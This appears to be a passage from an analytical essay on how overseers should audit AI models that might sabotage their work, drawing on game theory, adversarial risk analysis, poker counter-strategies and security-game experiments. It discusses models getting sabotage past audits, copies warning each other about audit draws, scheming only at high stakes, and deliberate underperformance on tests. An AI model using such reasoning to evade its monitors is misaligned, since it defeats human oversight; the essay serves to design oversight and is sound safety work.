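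Cryptographers faced the same difficulty. Shannon proved that a cipher can be secure against an enemy with unlimited time and manpower, but if the number of possible messages is finite, the cipher needs at least as many keys as messages. Most ciphers have far fewer. A simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter for another, has 26! possible keys (about 4 × 10²⁶), yet an unlimited enemy who intercepts about 30 letters of English can usually work out the message. Shannon therefore analysed "practical secrecy" separately, based on how much work it takes to break a cipher. Overseers can borrow this idea, but they don't have a comparably settled way to measure how much work it takes to get past an audit.

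Commenters on Shlegeris's essay raised similar objections. One, who had written a doctoral thesis on worst-case assumptions, expected most such assumptions to make the problem "entirely impossible". A related comment pointed out that someone has to choose which part of the environment to treat as the worst case. A commenter also argued that the maximin solution, even where it is easy to find, will be unacceptably bad in most cases. The worst-case standard is harder to meet than the average-case standard, because any solution acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average (the average loss can't exceed the maximum), but the reverse doesn't hold.

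Testing can also make a protocol look safer than it is, because an overseer usually can't compute the most damaging response to a real protocol. Instead, it asks people or another model to attack the protocol and counts the attacks that get through. If these attackers are weaker than the opponent the overseer has in mind, the count will be too low. Davis and colleagues trained poker strategies against a search program that could exploit an opponent better the more it sampled that opponent's play. Each resulting strategy did better than a near-equilibrium strategy against search programs that were no stronger than its training partner, but programs that took far more samples could exploit it. Similarly, many machine learning defences that held against a fixed set of attacks failed once attackers adapted to them.

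### A worst case within stated limits

Proponents of the worst-case position can accept most of this and still reject detailed forecasts of the model's behaviour. They can assume limits on the opponent's behaviour and plan for the most damaging possibility within them. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach to mistakes. The defender assumes that the attacker may choose any action whose payoff is within δ (delta) of its best one, and will choose whichever of these harms the defender most. The defender doesn't need to know whether the attacker misread the policy, miscalculated, or has different aims from the ones the defender assumed.

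In the example with honest work, sabotage costs the model 2p − 1 on average. To rule it out for a model that would give up anything less than δ, the overseer needs

p = (1 + δ)/2

The overseer audits 51% of tasks when δ = 0.02, 60% when δ = 0.2, and all of them when δ = 1. Raising δ, the limit on the attacker's mistakes, moves the same formula from planning for near-perfect rationality to the maximin policy. Gan and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, the defender's result approaches what it would get against a perfectly rational attacker as δ shrinks to zero, so allowing for small mistakes worsens that result only slightly. In large games, however, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard.

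An overseer would need to assume at least three kinds of limit on the model. The first is on knowledge. For example, the model might know the audit probabilities but not the results of the random draws that decide which tasks are audited. The second is on skill, which includes how often the model can get sabotage past an audit and how large a mistake it might make. The third is on coordination between copies of the model. If one draw decides the audits for a whole batch of tasks, a copy whose sabotage the auditors catch could reveal the draw by warning the others. With a separate draw for each task, the other copies would learn nothing about the next audit from the warning. The overseer can therefore sometimes enforce a limit through the design of the protocol, which is safer than assuming it.

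The remaining limits are estimates, but making them requires less knowledge than a full forecast. To decide whether a model could get a fifth of its sabotage past the audits, the overseer doesn't need to know how often it would try, or how many steps ahead it reasons about its overseers. However, the guarantee holds only within the limit. An overseer who chooses δ = 0.2 and audits 60% of tasks expects to lose 0.60 per task, but loses 4.60 if the model sabotages regardless of the consequences for itself.

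## The case for assuming what has been measured

In that example, an overseer who audits every task loses 1 per task even if the model would never sabotage anything. Supporters of a calibrated assumption start from this loss. Audits take up reviewers' time, delays and blocked actions make the model less useful, and effort put into stopping a brilliant schemer isn't available for more likely failures.

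Suppose an hour of checking for ordinary mistakes prevents an average loss of 2 units. An hour of looking for sophisticated sabotage prevents a loss of 50 units if the model is a sophisticated saboteur, and nothing otherwise. Looking for sabotage is the better use of the hour only if the probability of facing such a model is above 2/50, or 4%. If the probability is 1%, every hour moved from mistakes to sabotage raises the expected loss by 1.5 units. An overseer who simply plans for the strongest opponent never estimates this probability, so they can't tell whether moving the hours reduces the expected loss.

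In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) make a similar complaint about game theory in general. They call its solutions pessimistic and expensive because it assumes the opponent will do as much damage as possible, while real opponents are often less ruthless or less calculating.

Treating the opponent as a force of nature, which doesn't react to defences, would also be wrong. *In the Opponent's Shoes*, Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller's review of behavioural research on terrorists, concludes that terrorists are neither fully rational nor irrational. Their targets don't always serve their long-term aims, but they weigh costs and risks, and they switch targets quickly when security tightens. A defender who extrapolated only from past attacks would miss the switch. *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*, compares the opponent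 in classical game theory to Mr. Spock and the opponent in classical risk analysis to Nature, and rejects both models. The calibrated position needs a forecast of an opponent between these two.

### Modelling the opponent's decision

Adversarial risk analysis, which David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks introduced in 2009, is a method for making such forecasts. The defender first writes down their own decision problem, with the available defences, the possible attacks and a value u(d, a) for each pair. They don't know π(a), the probability of each attack, so they estimate it by writing down the attacker's problem as the attacker would see it, including what the attacker wants, how likely it thinks each attack is to succeed, and which defence it expects.

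The defender doesn't know any of these inputs, so they put a probability distribution on each. They then draw one value from every distribution, work out which attack would be best for an attacker with those values, and repeat this thousands of times. The share of draws in which an attack comes out best is the estimate of π(a). Finally, the defender picks the defence d with the highest expected utility:

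sum over all attacks a of π(a) × u(d, a)

Banks and colleagues separate three kinds of uncertainty in this calculation. Aleatory uncertainty is about what happens once both sides have acted, such as whether an audit detects sabotage in the work it covers. Epistemic uncertainty is about the opponent's values, beliefs and resources. Concept uncertainty is about how the opponent makes decisions, including how deeply it reasons. The defender can assign probabilities to several ways the opponent might decide. Banks and colleagues give the example of an analyst who assigns one-third each to an opponent who seeks an equilibrium, a level-0 opponent and a level-1 opponent.

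The audit game with two kinds of work, A and B, shows the effect of such a mixture. The harm from missed sabotage is 3 in A and 1 in B, and the overseer can audit only one of them.

| How the model reasons | Probability | Chance that it sabotages A |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores audits | 1/3 | 100% |
| Expects the audit to go to A | 1/3 | 0% |
| Plays the equilibrium strategy | 1/3 | 25% |

Overall, the model sabotages A with probability 1.25/3, or about 42%. Always auditing A then loses 0.58 on average, compared with 1.25 for always auditing B and 0.75 for the maximin policy. The overseer should therefore always audit A, at least if the model doesn't know the policy.

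Rios and Rios Insua work through a larger case in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*. A government must decide whether to put undercover marshals on all flights, and terrorists, who don't know its choice, decide whether to attempt a hijacking. With marshals, the government values a safe outcome at 80 and a successful hijacking at 0. Without them, the values are 100 and 10. The government thinks an attempt would succeed 10% of the time with marshals and 80% without.

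The government believes the attacker is Class I with probability 0.8 and Class II with probability 0.2. It thinks a Class I attacker can analyse the government's own decision, so it simulates that analysis. It has no information about what the attacker thinks the government expects, so it treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It doesn't know how a Class II attacker reasons, only that such an attacker thinks marshals are likely (75% on average). In 10,000 simulated draws for each class, Class I attempts a hijacking 84% of the time and Class II 39%. Weighted by the class probabilities, the overall probability of an attempt is 0.75, and the expected utility is 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without.

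The maximin policy gives the same answer, because marshals are also better if an attempt is certain (72 against 28). The modelling would have changed the decision only if the estimated probability of an attempt had been below 31%, the point where the two options are equally good.

The methods disagree in another of Rios and Rios Insua's examples. A defender has secretly split its resources evenly between two sites, and the chance that a site survives an attack equals its share of the resources. The attacker can observe transfers between the sites but doesn't know the starting split, and the defender believes that the attacker overestimates Site 1's share. The analysis recommends moving 15% of the total from Site 1 to Site 2, and predicts that the attacker will still choose Site 2 with probability 0.94. The defender's chance of avoiding a successful attack is then

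0.94 × 0.65 + 0.06 × 0.35 = 0.63

An even split gives the defender a 0.50 chance of surviving an attack at either site. Exploiting the attacker's mistaken belief raises that chance by 0.13 if the forecast is right, but lowers it to 0.35 if the forecast is wrong and the attack comes at Site 1.

An AI model already has legitimate access, so its overseers are more like employers than airlines. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) applies the same method to insiders, and the defender again bases the forecast on uncertain estimates of the attacker's payoffs and beliefs.

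### Adding levels

A defender who models the attacker's model of the defender could keep adding levels forever. Rios and Rios Insua stop when the defender has no more information to add, put an uninformative distribution on whatever remains, and check whether the recommendation depends on that distribution. The number of levels in their analysis therefore depends on what the defender knows, and could differ from the number the attacker reasons through.

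Rothschild, McLay and Guikema (2012), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis with Incomplete Information*, use level-k reasoning to give the recursion a definite structure. They say this takes modest amounts of computing and expert judgement. In their example game, the attacker may or may not learn the defender's countermeasures before deciding whether and how to attack, and the depth of reasoning matters only if the attacker doesn't learn them.

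In the audit game, w, the probability that the model knows the policy, plays the same part. With the three-way mixture above, always auditing A has an average loss of

0.58 × (1 − w) + 1 × w

This reaches the maximin loss of 0.75 at w = 0.40. The break-even point was 0.69 when tests showed that a model that didn't know the policy made 80% of its attempts on A. The less predictable the uninformed model is, the smaller the risk of a leak the overseer should accept.

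*Interdicting attack plans with boundedly-rational players and multiple attackers* (DuBois, Peper and Albert, 2023) builds on this work for computer security. In its opening example, thieves can take either of two routes to steal a server, and the defender can afford one of three safeguards. With no safeguards, the right-hand route succeeds 10.2% of the time and the left-hand route 9%. Opportunists ignore defences and go right, so the best safeguard against them is the one that most reduces that route's chance of success. Slightly more strategic thieves expect this safeguard and go left, which calls for a different one. If 75% of the thieves are opportunists and 25% are strategic, the third safeguard is best, but it isn't the best against either group alone, so a defender who planned only for the average thief or only for the most strategic would not choose it.

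DuBois and colleagues then simulated 100 random networks in which the attackers' levels ran from 0 to 9 in equal shares. Attacks were least likely to succeed when the defender's beliefs about those levels were correct, and underestimating the levels was slightly worse than overestimating them. This gives some support to erring upwards, but the simulated attackers were built to follow the level-k rules. Planning for more depth also didn't always help. On one network, the attackers at levels 5 to 9 did best against defenders at levels 7 and 8.

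Adversarial risk analysis used to be impractical for large problems because most versions list every possible attack and defence. DuBois and colleagues avoid the list by treating an attack as a path through a network, and a fast approximation came within 1.7% of the best defence in all 40 of their test problems. *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games* (Camacho, Naveiro and Rios Insua, 2025) offers a simulation method for games with several stages. An overseer still has to list the actions the model might take.

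### Nuclear plants and AI developers

Nuclear regulators have long used a "design basis threat", an official description of the attackers that a facility's security must be able to defeat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2007 version includes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. A separate rule excuses plant operators from defending against enemies of the United States, such as foreign governments, so operators prepare for a serious opponent but not for the strongest one imaginable.

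Considerations other than the threat itself, such as the cost of defence, can influence which opponent a regulator assumes. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed the commission's process in 2006 and found it generally logical, but warned that consulting industry early had created an appearance of industry influence on the threat assessment. Adversarial risk analysis guards against this by including the cost of a defence in u(d, a) and the opponent's likely behaviour in π(a). A regulator who finds a defence too expensive can then decline to require it without pretending that the attack is unlikely.

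AI developers' safety frameworks set thresholds on what a model can do and require stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had two levels for "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches the first when it understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that without extra safeguards the developer can't rule out that it could seriously undermine human control. The framework proposed automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning as an initial safeguard. A model reaches the second level when the developer can't rule this out even with that monitoring in place.

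These levels describe what a model could get away with, which depends on its knowledge and skill as well as on how many steps ahead it thinks, so they have little to do with the k in level-k. The developer makes a calibrated assumption and applies a cautious standard of proof. Under "can't rule out", it adds safeguards when the evidence no longer excludes the danger, without waiting for evidence that the danger is real.

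### From an estimate to an assumption

A test result describes one model, on one day, with the prompts and tools that the testers happened to use. To turn it into an assumption, an overseer can add two allowances:

assumed ability = measured ability + what testing failed to draw out + rate of progress × time until the next test

Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation. Better prompts, extra tools, more time to reason or a little further training can all raise a score without a new model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed such techniques in 2023 and found that most of them improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase. An allowance of zero is therefore hard to defend, even for honest tests of a cooperative model. (A model that deliberately does badly is a separate problem,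 which no fixed allowance solves.)

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, explicitly allowed for models becoming more capable between tests. It called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, and set its warning line a sixfold increase below the dangerous level. Because that margin was larger than the interval between tests, a model that passed one test shouldn't have been able to reach the dangerous level before the next.

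How large the growth allowance should be depends on the pace of progress. Suppose the best score on an index of many benchmarks has been rising by 14 points a year. A developer's model scores 160, the overseer allows 5 points for elicitation, and the next test is six months away. The assumption should then be

160 + 5 + 7 = 172

Progress can also come in jumps. A single release that raised the best score by 5 points would add as much as the trend does in about four months.

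The trend may be out of date. If scores on the index were now rising at twice the old rate, the six-month allowance would grow from 7 points to 14, and the assumed score would rise from 172 to 179. To keep the allowance at 7, the overseer would have to test every three months.

An index of this kind doesn't measure reasoning about overseers, and the depth of a model's strategic reasoning could grow faster or slower than its general ability. An overseer without a trend for strategic reasoning has to use the trend for general ability instead, which is a reason to make the allowance generous. The growth term also applies differently to a model already in use, because its weights don't change between tests, though its tools, instructions and knowledge of past audits can. An overseer who keeps those fixed can justify a smaller allowance.

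### Whose probabilities?

Game theorists have objected to this way of analysing games since the early 1980s. The main objection is that it is hard to assess the probabilities of an adversary's actions. Rios and Rios Insua trace this objection to John Harsanyi, and Banks and colleagues also list Roger Myerson among the critics. Two competent analysts could put quite different probabilities on an opponent's reasoning, and each would get a precise answer from the calculation. The worry seems more serious for AI models than for terrorists, because nobody has decades of experience with scheming models.

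The usual reply is to check whether the disagreement would change the decision. In the air-marshal example, an analyst who believed every attacker was Class II would expect an attempt 39% of the time, and one who believed every attacker was Class I would expect one 84% of the time. Both figures are above the 31% threshold, so the two analysts would agree on marshals. They might still disagree about the distributions behind the 39% and the 84%, and would have to vary those as well.

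A similar check works for the audit game. Let z be the probability that the model ignores audits and o the probability that it expects an audit of A. Always auditing A beats the maximin policy against a model that doesn't know the policy whenever

o < 3z

An equilibrium player, meaning a perfectly strategic model, causes the same average loss under both policies, so analysts can compare the policies without agreeing on how common such models are. They only have to agree that models one step ahead of the overseer are less than three times as common as models that ignore audits.

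The check fails in the server example because the third safeguard is best when two-thirds of the thieves take the right-hand route, but protecting the left is better when they split evenly. In such cases, Rios and Rios Insua advise gathering more information before acting on the recommendation. Overseers can do this more easily than counterterrorism officials because they can run a model through thousands of test situations, though they can only test the situations they think of.

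Refusing to estimate doesn't remove the subjectivity either. The maximin policy is in effect a pessimistic forecast, and an ordinary equilibrium analysis needs figures for the opponent's payoffs. Banks and colleagues argue that adversarial risk analysis tends to give more robust answers than a Nash equilibrium, because it averages over uncertainty about the attacker while the equilibrium relies on single estimates. This averaging protects against errors that the distributions cover. *Robust Adversarial Risk Analysis* (McLay, Rothschild and Guikema, 2012) develops a version of the level-k method for defenders who want protection against errors in the estimates themselves.

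### Rare deep reasoners

An overseer could accurately estimate how most models reason and still misjudge the risk if a few unusually strategic models do most of the harm. Suppose 99% of models cause an average loss of 0.2 and the other 1% are unusually strategic. That 1% accounts for more than half of the expected loss if its average loss exceeds 19.8, which is 99 times the average for the rest.

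In the audit game, an overseer who always audits A never loses more than 1, however deeply the model reasons. The objection therefore needs a further premise, that deep reasoning lets a model cause harms that shallow reasoners can't cause at all, such as through a plan that takes months of good behaviour to prepare. This premise is plausible for some deployments, but it is far-fetched for a model that formats spreadsheets and can't access anything else, because few such plans are available to it.

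Where the premise holds, supporters of calibration can reply that expected utility already accounts for it. In the earlier choice between an hour on mistakes and an hour on sabotage, raising the loss that the sabotage check can prevent from 50 to 5,000 lowers the break-even probability from 4% to 0.04%. A calibrated overseer who thinks that one model in 200 is a sophisticated saboteur would then spend the hour on sabotage, as a worst-case overseer would. An overseer would go wrong by planning only for the typical model and leaving the rare ones out of the distribution.

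This reply works only if the overseer can estimate how likely the rare cases are. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.04% of models are sophisticated saboteurs, testers would have to examine about 7,500 independently trained models and find no saboteurs, and developers haven't trained nearly that many frontier models. Running more tests on the same model doesn't help much, because a model that schemes only when the stakes are high could pass all of them. The probability therefore has to come from judgement, and reasonable people might put it anywhere from 0.01% to 1%. The hour spent on sabotage prevents an expected loss of 0.5 at 0.01% and 50 at 1%, while the hour spent on mistakes prevents 2 either way. The better choice depends on which estimate the overseer uses, so by Rios and Rios Insua's own test, the overseer doesn't yet have a recommendation to act on.

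## The case for using an estimate while limiting the loss if it is wrong

One analyst may put the chance of a sophisticated saboteur at 0.01% and another at 1%, and the overseer has no feasible way to test which is right. It can still act on an estimate after deciding how much it is willing to lose if the estimate is wrong. In the audit game, this could mean auditing A 90% of the time, which is more often than under the maximin policy.

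Let q be the probability of auditing A. Missed sabotage costs 3 in A and 1 in B, and in tests a model that didn't know the policy made 80% of its attempts on A. Against this mostly naive model the overseer loses, on average,

0.8 × 3(1 − q) + 0.2 × q = 2.4 − 2.2q

If q is at least 75%, the most damaging model always sabotages B and causes the overseer an average loss of q.

| Share of audits on A | Loss to the mostly naive model | Largest average loss to any model |
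|---|---|---|
| 75% (maximin) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Going from 75% to 90% adds 0.15 to the largest possible loss and takes 0.33 off the expected one.

A supporter of calibration could correctly object that if the overseer knows w, the probability that the model knows the policy, then either always auditing A or the maximin policy is at least as good as auditing A 90% of the time. The argument for 90% therefore has to be that the overseer doesn't trust its value of w. For decisions that remain unstable after the analyst has used every source of information, *Robustness for Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Ríos Insua, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2016) suggests minimizing the largest regret and reporting the result with a warning that it isn't robust. Regret is the difference between a policy's loss and the loss of the best policy for the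 case that turns out to be true. The maximin policy has a regret of 0.55 if the model doesn't know the policy, and always auditing A has a regret of 0.25 if it does. Auditing A 90% of the time has a regret of 0.22 if the model doesn't know the policy and 0.15 if it does. The largest regret is smallest at about 92%, where it is 0.17 in both cases.

### A cap on exploitability

McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, build the cap on losses into the choice of strategy. They call a strategy ε-safe (epsilon-safe) if its average payoff can't fall more than ε below what the maximin policy guarantees, whatever the opponent does. The player picks the ε-safe strategy that does best against the predicted opponent. With ε = 0.15, the overseer in the audit game may put from 70% to 90% of its audits on A, and it chooses 90% because it predicts that the model prefers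 A.

With two kinds of work, this is the same as tossing a weighted coin to decide between the maximin policy and always auditing A. With more options, a player can often do better than the coin. The rock-paper-scissors player who expected rock played paper half the time and the other two moves a quarter each, which is the same as a weighted coin toss between the maximin policy and "always paper". That strategy earns 0.25 per round against rock and risks 0.25. The best ε-safe strategy with the same cap plays paper 58% of the time, rock 33% and scissors 8%. It earns 0.5 against rock for the same risk.

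The coin toss does worse because it protects against paper more than the cap requires. It loses 0.25 per round if the opponent switches to scissors and nothing if the opponent switches to paper, but only the larger loss counts toward the cap. The better strategy accepts some loss against paper by playing scissors less often, which helps because scissors loses to the predicted rock.

A fixed cap still lets an opponent take ε from the player in every round. McCracken and Bowling therefore adjust it as play goes on:

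next ε = current ε + a small allowance + (expected payoff this round − maximin payoff)

A player who is ahead may risk its winnings, and one who is behind moves back toward the maximin policy. The allowance shrinks each round. In rock-paper-scissors, it is 1 point in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on, for a total of about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds. The player's expected loss over those rounds can't exceed that total, however clever the opponent is.

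They tried this on 24 rock-paper-scissors programs from an international competition, each with its own way of modelling opponents. A 25th program played at random, which is the maximin policy, and finished 20th because it couldn't profit from anyone's mistakes. Adding the adjustable cap significantly raised the scores of 15 of the 24 programs and significantly lowered none. The worst program's score rose from −19,674 points to 101, while the best program's barely changed, from 4,123 to 4,116. But two programs that had been winning heavily against one weak opponent won less than half as much against it with the cap.

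An overseer can't simply copy the adjustable version, because it relies on the player seeing every move the opponent makes and so knowing whether it is ahead. Sabotage that the audits miss looks like honest work, so an overseer who misses a lot of it would raise ε while losing. McCracken and Bowling also say that their guarantee fails when actions have effects beyond the immediate payoff, as the theft of a model's weights would. A fixed cap needs no running score, so it seems the safer version for monitoring.

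### The restricted Nash response

Finding the best ε-safe strategy is easy in rock-paper-scissors but infeasible in a game the size of poker. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling instead compute an equilibrium of a modified game, in which the opponent follows the prediction with probability p and is otherwise free to do anything. They call the player's equilibrium strategy in this game a restricted Nash response. It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when p = 0 and a best response to the prediction when p = 1.

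They prove that for any p above 0, a restricted Nash response is also a best ε-safe strategy for some value of ε. The unrestricted part of the opponent always exploits the player's worst weakness, so the player's payoff in the modified game falls at a fixed rate as its exploitability rises. If another strategy were no more exploitable and did better against the prediction, it would also do better in the modified game, and the restricted Nash response would not be an equilibrium strategy. Choosing at random between two policies therefore can't improve on a restricted Nash response, and in large games it usually does worse.

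In the audit game, the restricted Nash response is the maximin policy when p is below 31% and "always audit A" when p is higher. This threshold matches the earlier break-even point of w = 0.69, since p = 1 − w. Rock-paper-scissors also has an intermediate answer. When p is between one-third and two-thirds, a player who predicts rock should play paper two-thirds of the time, rock one-third and scissors never. Larger games have many intermediate answers.

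Johanson and colleagues tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em, against seven existing programs and a new one that approximated an equilibrium. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 on this scale. A best response to one weak program, A60, won 2,170 from it but lost between 305 and 701 to each of the other opponents. They then built a restricted response to A60, choosing p to keep its exploitability near 100. This response won 582 from A60, compared with 93 for the near-equilibrium program, and lost at most 45 to any other opponent.

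Across the seven targets, the restricted responses won an average of 207 from the program they targeted, while the near-equilibrium program won an average of 64 from the same programs. Against the full field of eight opponents, both averaged about 56, because the restricted responses won less from the opponents they didn't target. An estimate of this kind is useful when it describes the actual opponent, and the poker results suggest that using it loses little when it doesn't.

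The restricted responses also held up better against small errors in the prediction. Two of the programs were nearly the same, yet the best response to one won about 30% less against the other than the best response to that other program did. For restricted responses, the difference was about 5%. This is useful to an overseer who tested an earlier version of the model.

### Predictions from thin evidence

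The theorem takes the prediction as given, but a prediction built from observations can be badly wrong in situations the observer hasn't seen. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, found that with fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the restricted response both more exploitable and less successful against the real opponent. A million games in which the opponent played itself didn't help either, because the opponent never entered large parts of the game and the prediction relied on a default guess there. Useful data came from pairing the opponent with a program that never folded, which forced the opponent into unfamiliar positions. Records of a model's ordinary work could have the same gap if that work rarely gave the model a chance to do harm, and testers would have to create such chances.

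Their solution, the data biased response, replaces the single p with a separate one for each situation. One version uses

p = P_max × n / (n + s)

where n is the number of observations in that situation, s sets how sceptical the player is of small samples, and P_max is the most it will ever trust the prediction. With s = 1 and P_max = 1, p is 0 with no observations, 50% after one and 90% after nine. Where there are no data, the player prepares for the worst. A similar version, tested with as few as 100 observed games, gained very little from them but also became only slightly more exploitable, provided that P_max was below 1.

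An overseer with 500 tests on code changes and none on months-long projects could rely on its estimate for the code changes and use the maximin policy for the projects. But the formula would set p at 99.8% for code changes, which seems too high, because p depends on the number of observations and not on whether the model behaved in them as it would in deployment. With a larger s, p would take more tests to get that high, but it would still get there. The overseer therefore has to set P_max low enough to account for doubt about whether the tests are representative.

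Computation is another obstacle. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, extend the restricted Nash response to games too large to solve in one piece, and their method again did much better than mixing two policies. But the computation grows with the number of moves already made, and they consider the method impractical for games with long sequences of moves. An agent that writes and runs code for hours makes many moves, so its overseer would probably have to solve a much simpler version of the problem.

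### Errors in the forecast

A level-k forecast depends on how many opponents reason at each level. McLay and colleagues developed a robust version for uncertainties that a defender can bound but can't describe with probabilities. The defender sets lower and upper limits on each uncertain quantity, works out the result under the worst combination of those limits, and chooses a defence based on that result.

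Suppose the overseer thinks that 20–50% of models ignore audits, 20–50% expect an audit of A and so sabotage B, and the rest play the equilibrium strategy, which sabotages A a quarter of the time. For "always audit A", the worst combination is 20% that ignore audits, 50% that expect an audit of A and 30% that play the equilibrium. These models sabotage A

0.20 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 27.5%

of the time, and the overseer loses 0.725. That is just under the maximin loss of 0.75, so always auditing A is better everywhere in the range. If the share that ignores audits could be as low as 10%, the worst-case loss rises to 0.80 and the robust choice is the maximin policy. A ten-point change in one limit reverses the decision.

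The limits also protect only against the errors they describe. If the model has read the policy, "always audit A" loses 1 regardless of what the overseer believed about levels. A cap on exploitability would cover that case too. Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, instead assumes that opponents are rational with a specified probability and may do anything otherwise. The earlier comparison between auditing 51% of tasks and auditing all of them had much the same structure, since auditing 51% was better only if fewer than 10% of models would sabotage against their own interest.

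A more accurate forecast doesn't always produce a better policy. Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2017), who study how defenders can learn attackers' responses from data, explain why accurate prediction isn't enough by itself. In the audit game, the best policy switches from always auditing B to always auditing A when the probability that the model sabotages A rises above 25%. Suppose the true probability is 30%. A forecast of 60% is far off, but it leads the overseer to always audit A, for a loss of 0.70. A forecast of 22% is much closer, but it leads the overseer to always audit B, for a loss of 0.90. With a cap of ε = 0.15, an overseer who believed the 22% forecast would put 70% of audits on A, the lowest share allowed, and would lose 0.76.

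### Where the cap leaves little room

How much a capped policy saves depends on the stakes. In the example with an honest option, an audit costs 1, unaudited sabotage costs D, and the maximin policy audits everything. If the overseer will accept a worst-case loss of 1 + ε per task, the share of tasks it can leave unaudited is at most

ε / (D − 1)

With ε = 1 and D = 10, that is 11% of tasks, which saves 0.11 per task if the model is honest. With D = 1,000, it is 0.1% of tasks, and the saving falls to 0.001. When the possible loss is very large, an overseer with a modest cap therefore does almost the same as one who assumes the worst case. The position matters most for the many deployments where sabotage would be damaging but not ruinous.

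Someone also has to choose ε, and no theorem helps with that. But choosing it means deciding how much loss is acceptable, which a manager can do without a view on how models reason. Analysts who disagree about w by a factor of ten may still agree on ε.

Like the maximin guarantee, the cap on losses holds only for the actions the overseer has listed. To verify the cap, the overseer also has to find the most damaging response to its own policy, which is often impossible for a real protocol.

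### Experiments with human attackers

Researchers who study security games have tested some of these ideas on people. In a typical experiment, three guards protect eight gates. A participant sees each gate's rewards and penalties for both sides and the probability that it is guarded, then picks one gate to attack. This is a commitment game in which the attacker knows the defender's policy exactly.

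One type of defender predicts the attacker with a model of human choice. BRQR, short for "best response to quantal response", assumes noisy attackers with a precision λ estimated from data, and picks the guard probabilities that do best against them. Its rival, MATCH, has no model of how people make mistakes. It assumes that the attacker will probably make its best move, and limits what any other move can cost the defender:

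defender's extra loss ≤ β × attacker's own loss from the mistake

The method limits how much the defender can lose from an attacker's mistake. The limit is close to zero when the mistake barely hurts the attacker, and it rises as the mistake hurts the attacker more. The parameter β scales this limit. Setting β to 0 gives the maximin guarantee, and a very large β gives the policy for a perfectly rational attacker.

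Applied to the audit example with D = 10, the rule with β = 1 requires

10(1 − p) ≤ 2p − 1

where p is again the share of tasks audited, so the overseer audits at least 11 tasks in 12. It loses 0.92 per task to a perfectly rational model, 0.98 to the clumsier one (λ = 3) and 1.75 to a model that always sabotages. The 51% policy, designed for a perfectly rational model, lost 0.51, 2.89 and 5.41 to the same three.

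*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) compared the two defenders on 100 new sets of payoffs, chosen so that their policies ranged from nearly the same to very different. MATCH did significantly better on 42 sets and BRQR on 6, with no significant difference on the other 52. Over the whole study, 363 people played 8,823 games.

In 83 of the 100 cases, a statistical test rejected the BRQR model's predictions of which gates people would attack. In the other 17, BRQR won 3, MATCH won 2, and 12 were draws. Pita and colleagues suggest, based on BRQR's few wins there, that even a decent model may not be enough. But 40 of MATCH's 42 wins came where the model had failed, so the results support the narrower conclusion that limiting the loss helps when the forecast is bad.

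BRQR still didn't beat MATCH when it was given more data. Pita and colleagues took 15 of the cases that MATCH had won, estimated λ separately for each, and ran them again with 41 players. MATCH won 8 and drew 7. Because BRQR had already lost all of these cases, the test was less favorable to it than a fresh sample would have been. The new estimates of λ ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, so precision wasn't a fixed property of people that a defender could measure in one game and use in another.

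A year later, a better model reversed the result. In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues kept the noisy choice but dropped the assumption that people calculate expected values. Their model instead has an attacker add up the guard probability, the reward and the penalty, each with its own weight. They estimated the weights from 33 people playing 10 games. The new model's predictions passed the statistical test in 51% of cases, against 8% for the old one. They called the defender built on it SU-BRQR (SU for "subjective utility").

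| Year | Attackers | Model-based defender | Its wins | No significant difference | MATCH wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Online workers, 8 targets | BRQR | 6 | 52 | 42 |
| 2013 | Online workers, 8 targets | SU-BRQR | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| 2013 | Intelligence experts, 8 targets | SU-BRQR, same weights | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| 2013 | Online workers, 24 targets | SU-BRQR, same weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| 2013 | Online workers, 24 targets | SU-BRQR, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

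The experts were serving or had served in an elite unit of the Israeli Intelligence Corps. Against them, SU-BRQR's lead in significant results shrank from 13–1 to 6–3. Fewer significant results would be expected with only 27 experts, compared with at least 45 workers per game. But sample size can't be the whole explanation, because SU-BRQR had the higher average, ignoring significance, in 16 of 22 cases against the workers and only 11 against the experts. Its lead also shrank when online workers faced 24 targets instead of 8, and recovered after Nguyen and colleagues estimated new weights from 388 choices in the larger game.

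So a poor model of the attackers did worse than a policy that limited the damage from mistakes. A good model did better than that policy but lost much of its advantage when the attackers or the game changed. An overseer who tests one version of an AI model and deploys the next is in a similar position to a defender who uses the old weights.

Nguyen and colleagues also combined the two approaches by giving MATCH the better model of what attackers value and using the same model to choose β. SU-BRQR led this version by only 5–3, with 14 draws. They still preferred SU-BRQR, partly because searching for a good β requires a lot of computation in large games. An overseer might well prefer the combination, because it did almost as well in these tests and still limited the defender's loss according to the size of the attacker's mistake.

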